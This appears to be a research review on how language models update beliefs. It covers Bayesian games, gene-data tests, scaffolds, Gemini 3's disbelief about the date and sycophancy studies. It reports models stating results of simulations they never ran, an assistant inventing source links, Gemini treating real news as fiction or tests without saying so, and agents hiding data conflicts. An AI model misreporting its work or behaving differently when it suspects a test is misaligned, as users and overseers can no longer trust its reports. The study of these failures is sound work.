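*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests the calculation in two games. One is 20 Questions, where the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The exact probability of each answer for every animal is unknown, so the researchers asked the model to estimate these probabilities and checked whether its credences were consistent with its estimates.

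The other game, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer. A program generates eight classes of protein and six experiments, and randomly sets the probability of each result for each class. The model receives the prior, all these probabilities and the results so far, and must state its credence in each class. The researchers compare its answer with the exact posterior.

All five models that answered without first reasoning in writing departed far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. The newer models often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little credence. The errors also affected which experiments the models chose. By the end, their credence in the right answer averaged more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian choosing its own experiments.

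Written reasoning removed most of the error. The three models that could reason came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. In the hard version, no formula gives the probabilities, so models must estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but did badly when it couldn't run code. Models without code execution sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

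A model's credences may still differ from one conversation to the next. When Filbry and colleagues asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, they could usually construct a Dutch book from more than half of the sets of answers. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, they could do so for only 10 percent of Gemini's sets and one of the 30 sets from Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model. An agent that works over many sessions therefore needs a stored record of its credences.

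ProteinWorld tests calculation using fictional proteins and a prior supplied by the researchers, so the model has no existing beliefs about the proteins to overcome. A model assisting a biologist, however, already has beliefs about real genes before it sees any data.

### Changing the data behind a familiar question

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents on 18 multiple-choice questions taken from published biology studies. Each question comes with data on how active each gene is in individual cells. The researchers made three altered versions of the data:

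- *Intact*: they shuffled and renamed entries without changing which answer the data support.
- *Withdrawn*: they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
- *Reversed*: they changed the data to support a different answer.

They chose a statistic for each question in advance and recomputed it on every file to confirm that each change had worked.

One question is which gene a study used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. In the withdrawn version, the researchers deleted it from the data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In the reversed version, the researchers swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so PAX7 became the gene most active in endothelial cells. The agents still answered PECAM1 in 11 of 16 runs.

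To measure this, Zhang and Li define *evidence-grounded accuracy*, which counts a correct answer only if the same agent also responds correctly to two changes in the evidence. When the evidence is removed, the agent must change its answer or say that the data are insufficient to answer the question. When the evidence is reversed, it must switch to the newly supported answer.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
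|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95 percent accuracy with the data and 83 percent without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41 percent. Chance variation does not explain the gap, because their answers to the original and intact versions agreed 98 percent of the time, as often as answers from two runs on the same file.

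When the evidence was missing, the Claude models said in only 35 percent of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84 percent of those runs they still gave the original answer. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". The format was partly responsible because it required the agents to choose one of the options. Adding an option to say that the data were insufficient more than halved the credit they got for the original answer. The added option did not help with reversed data, which do support an answer.

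### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might ignore reversed data because it cannot analyze them or because its prior knowledge overrides them. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the tasks. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognize the genes.

| Claude models on ten gene tasks | Real names | Hidden names |
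|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the original data hardly changed, so the agents could evidently do the analysis. They followed the reversed data much more often, which suggests that their knowledge of the genes had been making them less likely to do so. Haiku 4.5 knew the fewest answers in advance and followed the data most often, which supports the same explanation, but only weakly because so few models were compared.

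Knowledge can also be a good reason to distrust a file. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and PAX7 is a well-known marker of muscle stem cells. An agent that finds their patterns exchanged might reasonably suspect that the labels were mixed up, as they were in this experiment. The question also asked which gene the study had used, and the true answer was still PECAM1. Evidence-grounded accuracy therefore counts some reasonable answers as failures.

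However, an agent with such suspicions should report them, and in most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. They did seem to notice that something was wrong, because they claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13 percent of the runs where they kept it, compared with 84 percent of the runs where they followed the reversal. A user who wanted to know what the new data showed would have received the textbook answer with little explanation of why the data contradicted it.

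Suspicion also explains only some of the cases. Some reversals changed only the proportions of cell types, which is biologically ordinary, yet the Claude models followed those just slightly more often, in 67 percent of runs. A third of runs kept the original answer on questions about which cells were most common, but none did on questions about how the proportions differed between conditions.

Current scoring methods make the problem harder to see. The benchmark marks answers against the original key, so when the data were reversed, a run that followed them scored below one that ignored them nearly nine times in ten. Language models acting as judges ranked the runs in much the same way, even though they could read the agent's analysis. When told that matching the key was not enough, the judges usually preferred the run that had followed the data. Training a model on the ordinary scores could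 therefore reward it for ignoring surprising evidence.

### How scientific agents use their results

In longer investigations, an agent gathers its own evidence and has many chances to revise its beliefs. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution.

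To study the reasoning, the researchers sampled *traces* (records of what an agent wrote and did) that contained explicit written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and marked how they were connected. The researchers looked for patterns in the resulting graphs. On 25 traces that people also labeled, Claude agreed with them 95.7 percent of the time.

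| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers a result and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 percent figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. The 26 percent figure is hard to interpret as a measure of how willing the agents were to change their minds, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct may never have encountered evidence against it. Ignored evidence was most common in tasks with a fixed procedure, where it appeared in 82 percent of traces but may matter less. It also appeared in 60 percent of traces from tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, where an unused result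 is more likely to be a mistake.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the models and that better *scaffolds*, the programs that prompt a model and run its tools, will not fix it. In their analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. However, the two scaffolds they compared differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions, and neither required it to say what a result implied for its hypotheses. The models were also older than those Zhang and Li tested, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

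### Making an agent record its beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that does impose such a requirement. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent registers each hypothesis with a credence and a prediction that it can test. The rules are strict about what happens next:

1. The agent can change a credence only by attaching a piece of evidence and explaining the change.
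2. If the evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must first certify that the result is trustworthy. Otherwise the credence stays the same.
3. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a credence of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve one that it cannot test further, but must give a reason.

The agent, running on GPT-5.5, investigated which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. A comparison agent, which had the same tools but made ordinary plans, spent 83 percent of its counted steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol usually changed a credence after getting evidence. It gave a plausible explanation based on the atoms' electrons a credence of 0.50, then lowered this to 0.14 after testing. It then refined the explanation and refuted the new version too.

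The comparison included only three runs of each agent. The comparison agent had no tool for recording credences, so its belief updates counted only if it stated them in words. The protocol clearly made revision visible, but the study does not show that it made the conclusions more accurate. The agent using the protocol chose the size of each change in credence and certified its own evidence. It could calculate each change if it first stated how probable each result was under each hypothesis, as the models in ProteinWorld did.

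The protocol also never overturned a firm belief, since every hypothesis that started with a credence above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have been confident only when it had good reason to be, or may not have tested the hypotheses it favored severely enough.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a scaffold can help. Its system, EpiCompass, checks every hypothesis against all the experiments so far and labels each result as supporting it, conflicting with it or neither. The model then divides its credence among the hypotheses. When it proposes a new one, it generates four candidates and picks the most promising. It must review the whole record before submitting a final answer.

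In NewtonBench, one of the tests of EpiCompass, an agent must discover physical laws that the designers have deliberately altered, so relying on the textbook version gives the wrong answer. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, EpiCompass raised accuracy from 46.6 to 60.9 percent. The agent recognized conflicting evidence but failed to revise its belief in 15.7 percent of runs with a simple scaffold and 9.5 percent with EpiCompass. On a chemistry benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 79.0 percent.

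Updating beliefs accounts for only part of the gain. When Yu and colleagues removed that step, accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on NewtonBench and 11.1 points on the chemistry tasks. The rest of the gain came from generating more candidates and checking the final answer. A scaffold can evidently make a model use contrary evidence more often, but the remaining 9.5 percent shows that writing down a conflict does not always resolve it.

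### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025 and treated nearly all the evidence of the date as fake. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying the model a day before its release on 18 November, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024.

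*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account of showing the model articles, images and Wikipedia entries. The model accused him of generating them with AI and pointed to small details as "dead giveaways". He then realized he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, the model looked up the date and accepted that he had been right.

The model could dismiss everything Karpathy had supplied by doubting his honesty, but he did not control the source of the search results. The model may also have had some reason to doubt him, since Karpathy thought he had an early version with outdated standing instructions from its developer. If those instructions gave an earlier date, they contradicted him, and the model had reason to trust them.

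The problem sometimes persisted even when the model was given correct instructions or ran a search. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also describes how Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. Its instructions gave the correct date, but summaries of its reasoning show that it treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future. It returned the edits without mentioning this. Blair also reports that it often put the chance of being in a simulated environment above 99 percent, and that searching often made it more confident of this.

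Users described similar behavior in 2026. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model's reasoning calls news from search "almost certainly simulated" and treats the stated date, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of this. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. In other cases the belief affected the answer. A user in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* showed a Gemini model a log with a 2026 date, and the model attributed the date to a bug in the log. Another user, in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, found that a coding assistant had made up links to sources, and the assistant then explained why it thought 2026 was still to come. These anecdotes concern one family of models and do not establish how common the error is or whether later models make it.

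### When disbelief is reasonable

A language model has good reason to be suspicious, because developers test models in invented situations and some users try to deceive them. The agents in Zhang and Li's experiment did receive doctored files. But even a model that is often tested should still judge correctly how likely an observation would be in an ordinary conversation.

Suppose one conversation in ten is a test, and half of all tests show the model a date later than its training data. Nearly every ordinary conversation also has a later date, because people use models for months or years after they are trained. A model that overlooks this might assume that only one ordinary conversation in 1,000 has one. The table shows the model's credence that it is in a test once it sees a later date, under each assumption.

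| Assumed chance of a later date in an ordinary conversation | Credence in a test before | Credence in a test after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 98% |

A model that expects a gap between its training data and the present should treat a later date as slight evidence against a test, while one that starts with the same suspicion but doesn't expect the gap would become almost certain it was being tested. Blair suspects that training on too many evaluations taught Gemini to expect tests everywhere. That could contribute, but even a model that thought half its conversations were tests should lower its credence to 33 percent on seeing a later date, if it understood when people would be using it. Developers could therefore address much of the problem by teaching models to expect the gap.

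Doubt about a particular document is often reasonable. Anyone can now produce a convincing fake article or photograph, so a model should give more weight to evidence from a source that the person supplying the document does not control. This approach fails if the model suspects its whole environment is simulated, because a tester who controls the environment can also control search results. No further observation is then sure to settle the matter, and the model has to decide how to act while still in doubt.

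When a model is unsure whether evidence is real, it can decide how to treat it by comparing the harm each mistake could do. If it treats a simulated log as real, it usually wastes a little effort. If it treats a real log as simulated, it may overlook a genuine fault or take a harmful action because it believes nothing is at stake. It should therefore normally act as if the evidence is real and tell the user about any doubt that could affect the answer. The exception is when believing a false document would be dangerous. For example, if someone presents a letter authorizing the model to delete a hospital's records, the model should refuse until it can confirm the authorization independently.

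## Whether language models can yield to evidence without yielding to pressure

Often the only thing that contradicts a model's answer is a user who says it is wrong. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Developers want models to stop abandoning correct answers whenever users object, but a model that ignored objections would miss its mistakes.

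### What an objection is worth

A bare objection is still evidence, because a user who knows anything about the subject objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. When the user objects, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by

P(user objects | answer right) / P(user objects | answer wrong)

Suppose 90 percent of this user's past objections were right. Converting that record into a likelihood ratio also requires the share of the answers she checked that were wrong. If half were wrong, she was nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, so the odds that the model's answer is right fall from 4:1 to 4:9, or 31 percent. If her record comes from answers like this one, of which only 20 percent were wrong, the 90 percent figure already accounts for how often such answers are wrong, and the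 model's confidence should be 10 percent.

| Share of her objections that were right | Model's new credence, if half the answers she checked were wrong | Model's new credence, if 20 percent were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that the user is sincere, gives no reasons, and makes mistakes independently of the model's.

A model that becomes less confident in its answer does not always need to change it. If a question has four options and the model's credence in its answer falls to 31 percent, the other three may have 23 percent each. The original answer is then still the best guess, and the model should keep it and admit its doubt. If the user names the option she prefers, that option gets more of the remaining credence, and the model may have to switch to it.

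Repeating an objection should add almost no evidence, because a user who was wrong the first time will usually be wrong again. Suppose that, in a sample where half the answers were wrong, 60 percent of a user's objections were right. One objection from her should then lower the model's credence in an answer from 80 to 73 percent. If the model mistook five repetitions for five independent opinions, it would lower its credence to 35 percent.

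### Measuring both kinds of change

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish two ways in which a model can change its answer:

- *Unsupported yielding*: the model's first answer is correct, the user disagrees without adding information, and the model switches to a wrong answer.
- *Rational updating*: the model's first answer is wrong, it receives relevant evidence, and it switches to the correct answer.

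Their test has two turns. The model answers a question, then receives either a challenge ("I think the answer is ... Are you sure?", with a wrong answer filled in) or a reference note that supports the correct answer. In a variant, the user presents the note's content as her own opinion. The researchers tested four small open models on 5,105 questions from four datasets.

On average, the two Llama models gave up more than 70 percent of their correct answers when challenged, while Gemma-3-4B gave up 50 percent and Qwen3-8B gave up 17 percent. When given a reference note, the models corrected 54 to 64 percent of their wrong answers. All four corrected fewer answers when the same content came as the user's opinion.

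The researchers then trained the models by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. They trained one version to keep correct answers under pressure, a second to accept evidence, and a third on both sets of pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions, in percentage points.

| Questions | Yielding, trained against pressure | Updating, trained against pressure | Yielding, trained on both | Updating, trained on both |
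|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Across the models and datasets, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, updating got worse with at least one version of the note, though sometimes by three points or less. The other four cases were all on Qwen, which yielded little before training and more afterward. Combined training did better, and nothing got worse in nine of 16 cases. Training on the preferred responses alone gave similar results.

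Ma and colleagues also identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior. Between 38 and 90 percent of these were the same for both, compared with less than 0.03 percent expected by chance. However, they identified both sets by comparing a model that had received a second message with one that had not, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any follow-up, whatever it says.

They also tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answers. When they removed the part shared by the patterns for yielding and updating, ten of the 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from five. The gains were mostly a few points, measured on one small set of questions.

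### Do models defer to users or to claims in general?

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that models give in to users largely because they give in to claims of all kinds. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied its stated source.

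The models adopted the wrong option far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. But the user had more influence than an acquaintance with no stated expertise.

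To test whether the models were seeking approval, the researchers told them in some runs that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's claim had about the same effect as before.

The researchers then compared how often each model adopted a claim from the user and the same claim from a reliable source, using questions that the model had initially answered wrong half the time. Opus 5 followed the user 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted a reliable source's correction only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. That comparison alone proves little, since a model that is surer of its answers will resist everyone. Changing a single model gives better evidence. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. The reductions in following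 the user and in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in two open models, on which the researchers also tried steering.

In the open models, they also set 1,000 of several billion weights to zero, using only examples of yielding to users to choose them. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding fell from 57 to 38 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 51 to 29 percent, with little change in general ability. The change also reduced the influence of reliable sources. When such a source gave the correct answer, the shift in the model's log odds toward that answer fell from 6.1 to 2.9 in Llama and by a quarter in Qwen. When they chose weights using examples of following reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Yielding to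 users and following reliable sources therefore share only part of their mechanism.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tests of a cure for sycophancy should also check whether the model still accepts good corrections, and that a real cure will probably need training aimed at separating the two behaviors. They found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces flattery of users' work or opinions. Their reliable sources only asserted an answer, as the users did, so the results concern how models treat testimony. A model might respond differently to evidence it can check.

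### Varying evidence and pressure separately

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, varied evidence and pressure independently around the same claim. One example is whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The model sees four versions of the case, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without a demand from someone who wants a particular conclusion. Versions without the fact include a similar cue that carries no information, and versions without the demand include a similar person who expresses no preference.

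They ran 36 such scenarios three times each on Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. The scores below range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model moved toward the favored conclusion more often than away from it.

| Model | Response | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Judgment of the claim | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recommended action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Judgment of the claim | 0.20 | 0.02 |
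| Llama3.1-8B | Recommended action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Evidence had a clear effect on the judgments of both Qwen and Llama, while pressure had a clear effect only on Qwen, in both its judgments and its recommendations. No other effect was clearly different from zero. Qwen's judgments followed evidence more than pressure, but its recommendations followed pressure and showed no clear response to evidence. Some of the effect of pressure on recommendations may be defensible, since what a manager or patient wants can be a reason to act without being evidence. When the models had to state a probability, Llama moved about 9 points away from what the person demanded.

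Guo and Cui also tested instructions on 12 of the scenarios, with Gemma3-12B as an additional model. Telling Gemma to resist pressure reduced its average movement toward the demanded conclusion by 9 points. But the total size of its movements under pressure rose by 7 points, because it sometimes moved the opposite way. This is also an error, because a demand isn't evidence for or against a claim. Telling Gemma both to resist pressure and to update on evidence increased its response to evidence under pressure by 23 points. The other two models' results were too uncertain to show whether the instruction helped them.

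### Recording beliefs before reading the reply

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, starts from the log form of Bayes' rule:

log odds after the reply = log odds before the reply + weight of the reply

A model that assesses its work only after reading a complaint can confuse these terms, because the complaint may lead it to discount checks it has already made. Bui's method therefore has the agent work in this order:

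1. Before seeing the reply, list the main claims its work depends on, the evidence for each and a confidence from 0 to 1.
2. Read the reply and decide which claims it concerns.
3. If the confidence in such a claim was at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, keep the work and ask which case failed. If the complaint is specific, check it.
4. If the confidence was below 0.5, fix the claim the complaint identifies, or ask if it could refer to several.

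Bui tested five Gemini models. In one experiment, each model reviewed 20 finished reports or calculations, 15 of them sound and five flawed, and the user complained about all 20. The models spoiled 55 percent of the sound drafts when they wrote no record, 12 percent when they wrote a record before reading the complaint, and 45 percent when they wrote the same record afterward. Writing the record first only slightly reduced the share of flawed drafts they fixed, from 96 to 92 percent.

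Bui tested four models on 476 difficult exam questions with hints from a user, half of them right and half wrong. A model's score was the average of the share of wrong hints it resisted and the share of right hints it accepted. The record raised this score by 6 to 7 points in the four models. But telling a model to stand firm unless it saw new evidence brought the score within 3 points of the same result.

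Other tests show a clear drawback. Confidence recorded in advance, like any Bayesian prior, helps only if it was justified. In a review of finished code, Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped breaking correct work after mistaken complaints, but it made no edit in response to 10 of 26 valid bug reports, compared with 4 of 24 before. In a financial test, its success rate fell from 74 to 42 percent. Its first calculations were often wrong and most of the user's replies contained helpful hints, so the record mainly made it keep its errors. Gemini 4.0 Argon, whose first calculations were better, fell only from 86 to 84 percent.

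The record is meant to help the agent resist pressure, but the agent can also record that pressure as evidence. In one coding session, the agent held firm against a vague complaint, but in its next record it cited the complaint as evidence that the code needed work. After another complaint, it rewrote the code, and the new version no longer met five of the six goals the old one had met.

### Can a model be argued out of 2 + 2 = 4?

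In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged language models on beliefs that hardly any conversation should change: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, with five conversations for each belief.

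They offered no evidence against any of the beliefs. Some of their messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others exploited the model's earlier concessions, criticized its way of arguing, or claimed that a model cannot know anything because it only repeats its training data. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

No model held firm throughout. Older models typically gave in within three to eight turns, often to appeals to friendship. Some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but eventually gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything. In AGM terms, the models treated a concession they had just made as more entrenched than arithmetic. A more stable agent could admit that it had no answer to a skeptical argument and still keep its belief.

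Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having given in if it did so in at least one of five conversations, and they do not report how often each model gave in. They also did not test people in the same conversations. The study shows that determined users could talk all 16 models out of such beliefs, but not how likely this is in ordinary use.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Ma et al. and Shapira et al. agree that measures against sycophancy often make models less responsive to good information. Belief-R, a 2024 test by Wilie et al., gave an earlier sign of this. Bui cites it as showing that models open to evidence also risked dropping sound conclusions.

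Studies have found different results for how easily the same model yields to pressure. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 71 percent of its correct answers in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, but pressure had almost no average effect on its judgments in Guo and Cui's scenarios. The kind of pressure probably explains much of the difference. A user who proposes another answer is giving testimony, but one who demands an outcome may only be expressing a wish. A model's "sycophancy rate" therefore means little without a description of the test.

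Vague complaints make part of the trade-off unavoidable. If a user says only "that's wrong", the model cannot tell from her words whether she has found a mistake. The more often it keeps its answer, the more real mistakes it will miss, much as a detector with fewer false alarms takes longer to detect a change. But Bayes' rule allows a model to resist a bare challenge and still take account of a reference note, because the note is much stronger evidence.

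That larger part of the trade-off seems to come from training. Llama-3.1-8B's updating score on fact checking fell by more than 50 points when its training covered only pressure, but did not fall when the training also covered evidence. Even with shared neurons, further training could teach a model to use them differently for evidence and for pressure. However, combined training failed in nearly half the cases, and the evidence about mechanisms comes from models with at most eight billion parameters. None of the studies compared a model before and after its original training on human preferences, so they cannot show that this training created the problem.

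An agent can reduce the inherent part by asking for better evidence. In one of Bui's coding sessions, a user said the cookie handling did not seem right, although the code passed all 153 tests. The ordinary agent apologized, rewrote the code and broke three tests. The agent with a record kept the code and asked which case needed changing. The agent can test any case the user names, and if she can't name one, her objection is weaker evidence than it first seemed.
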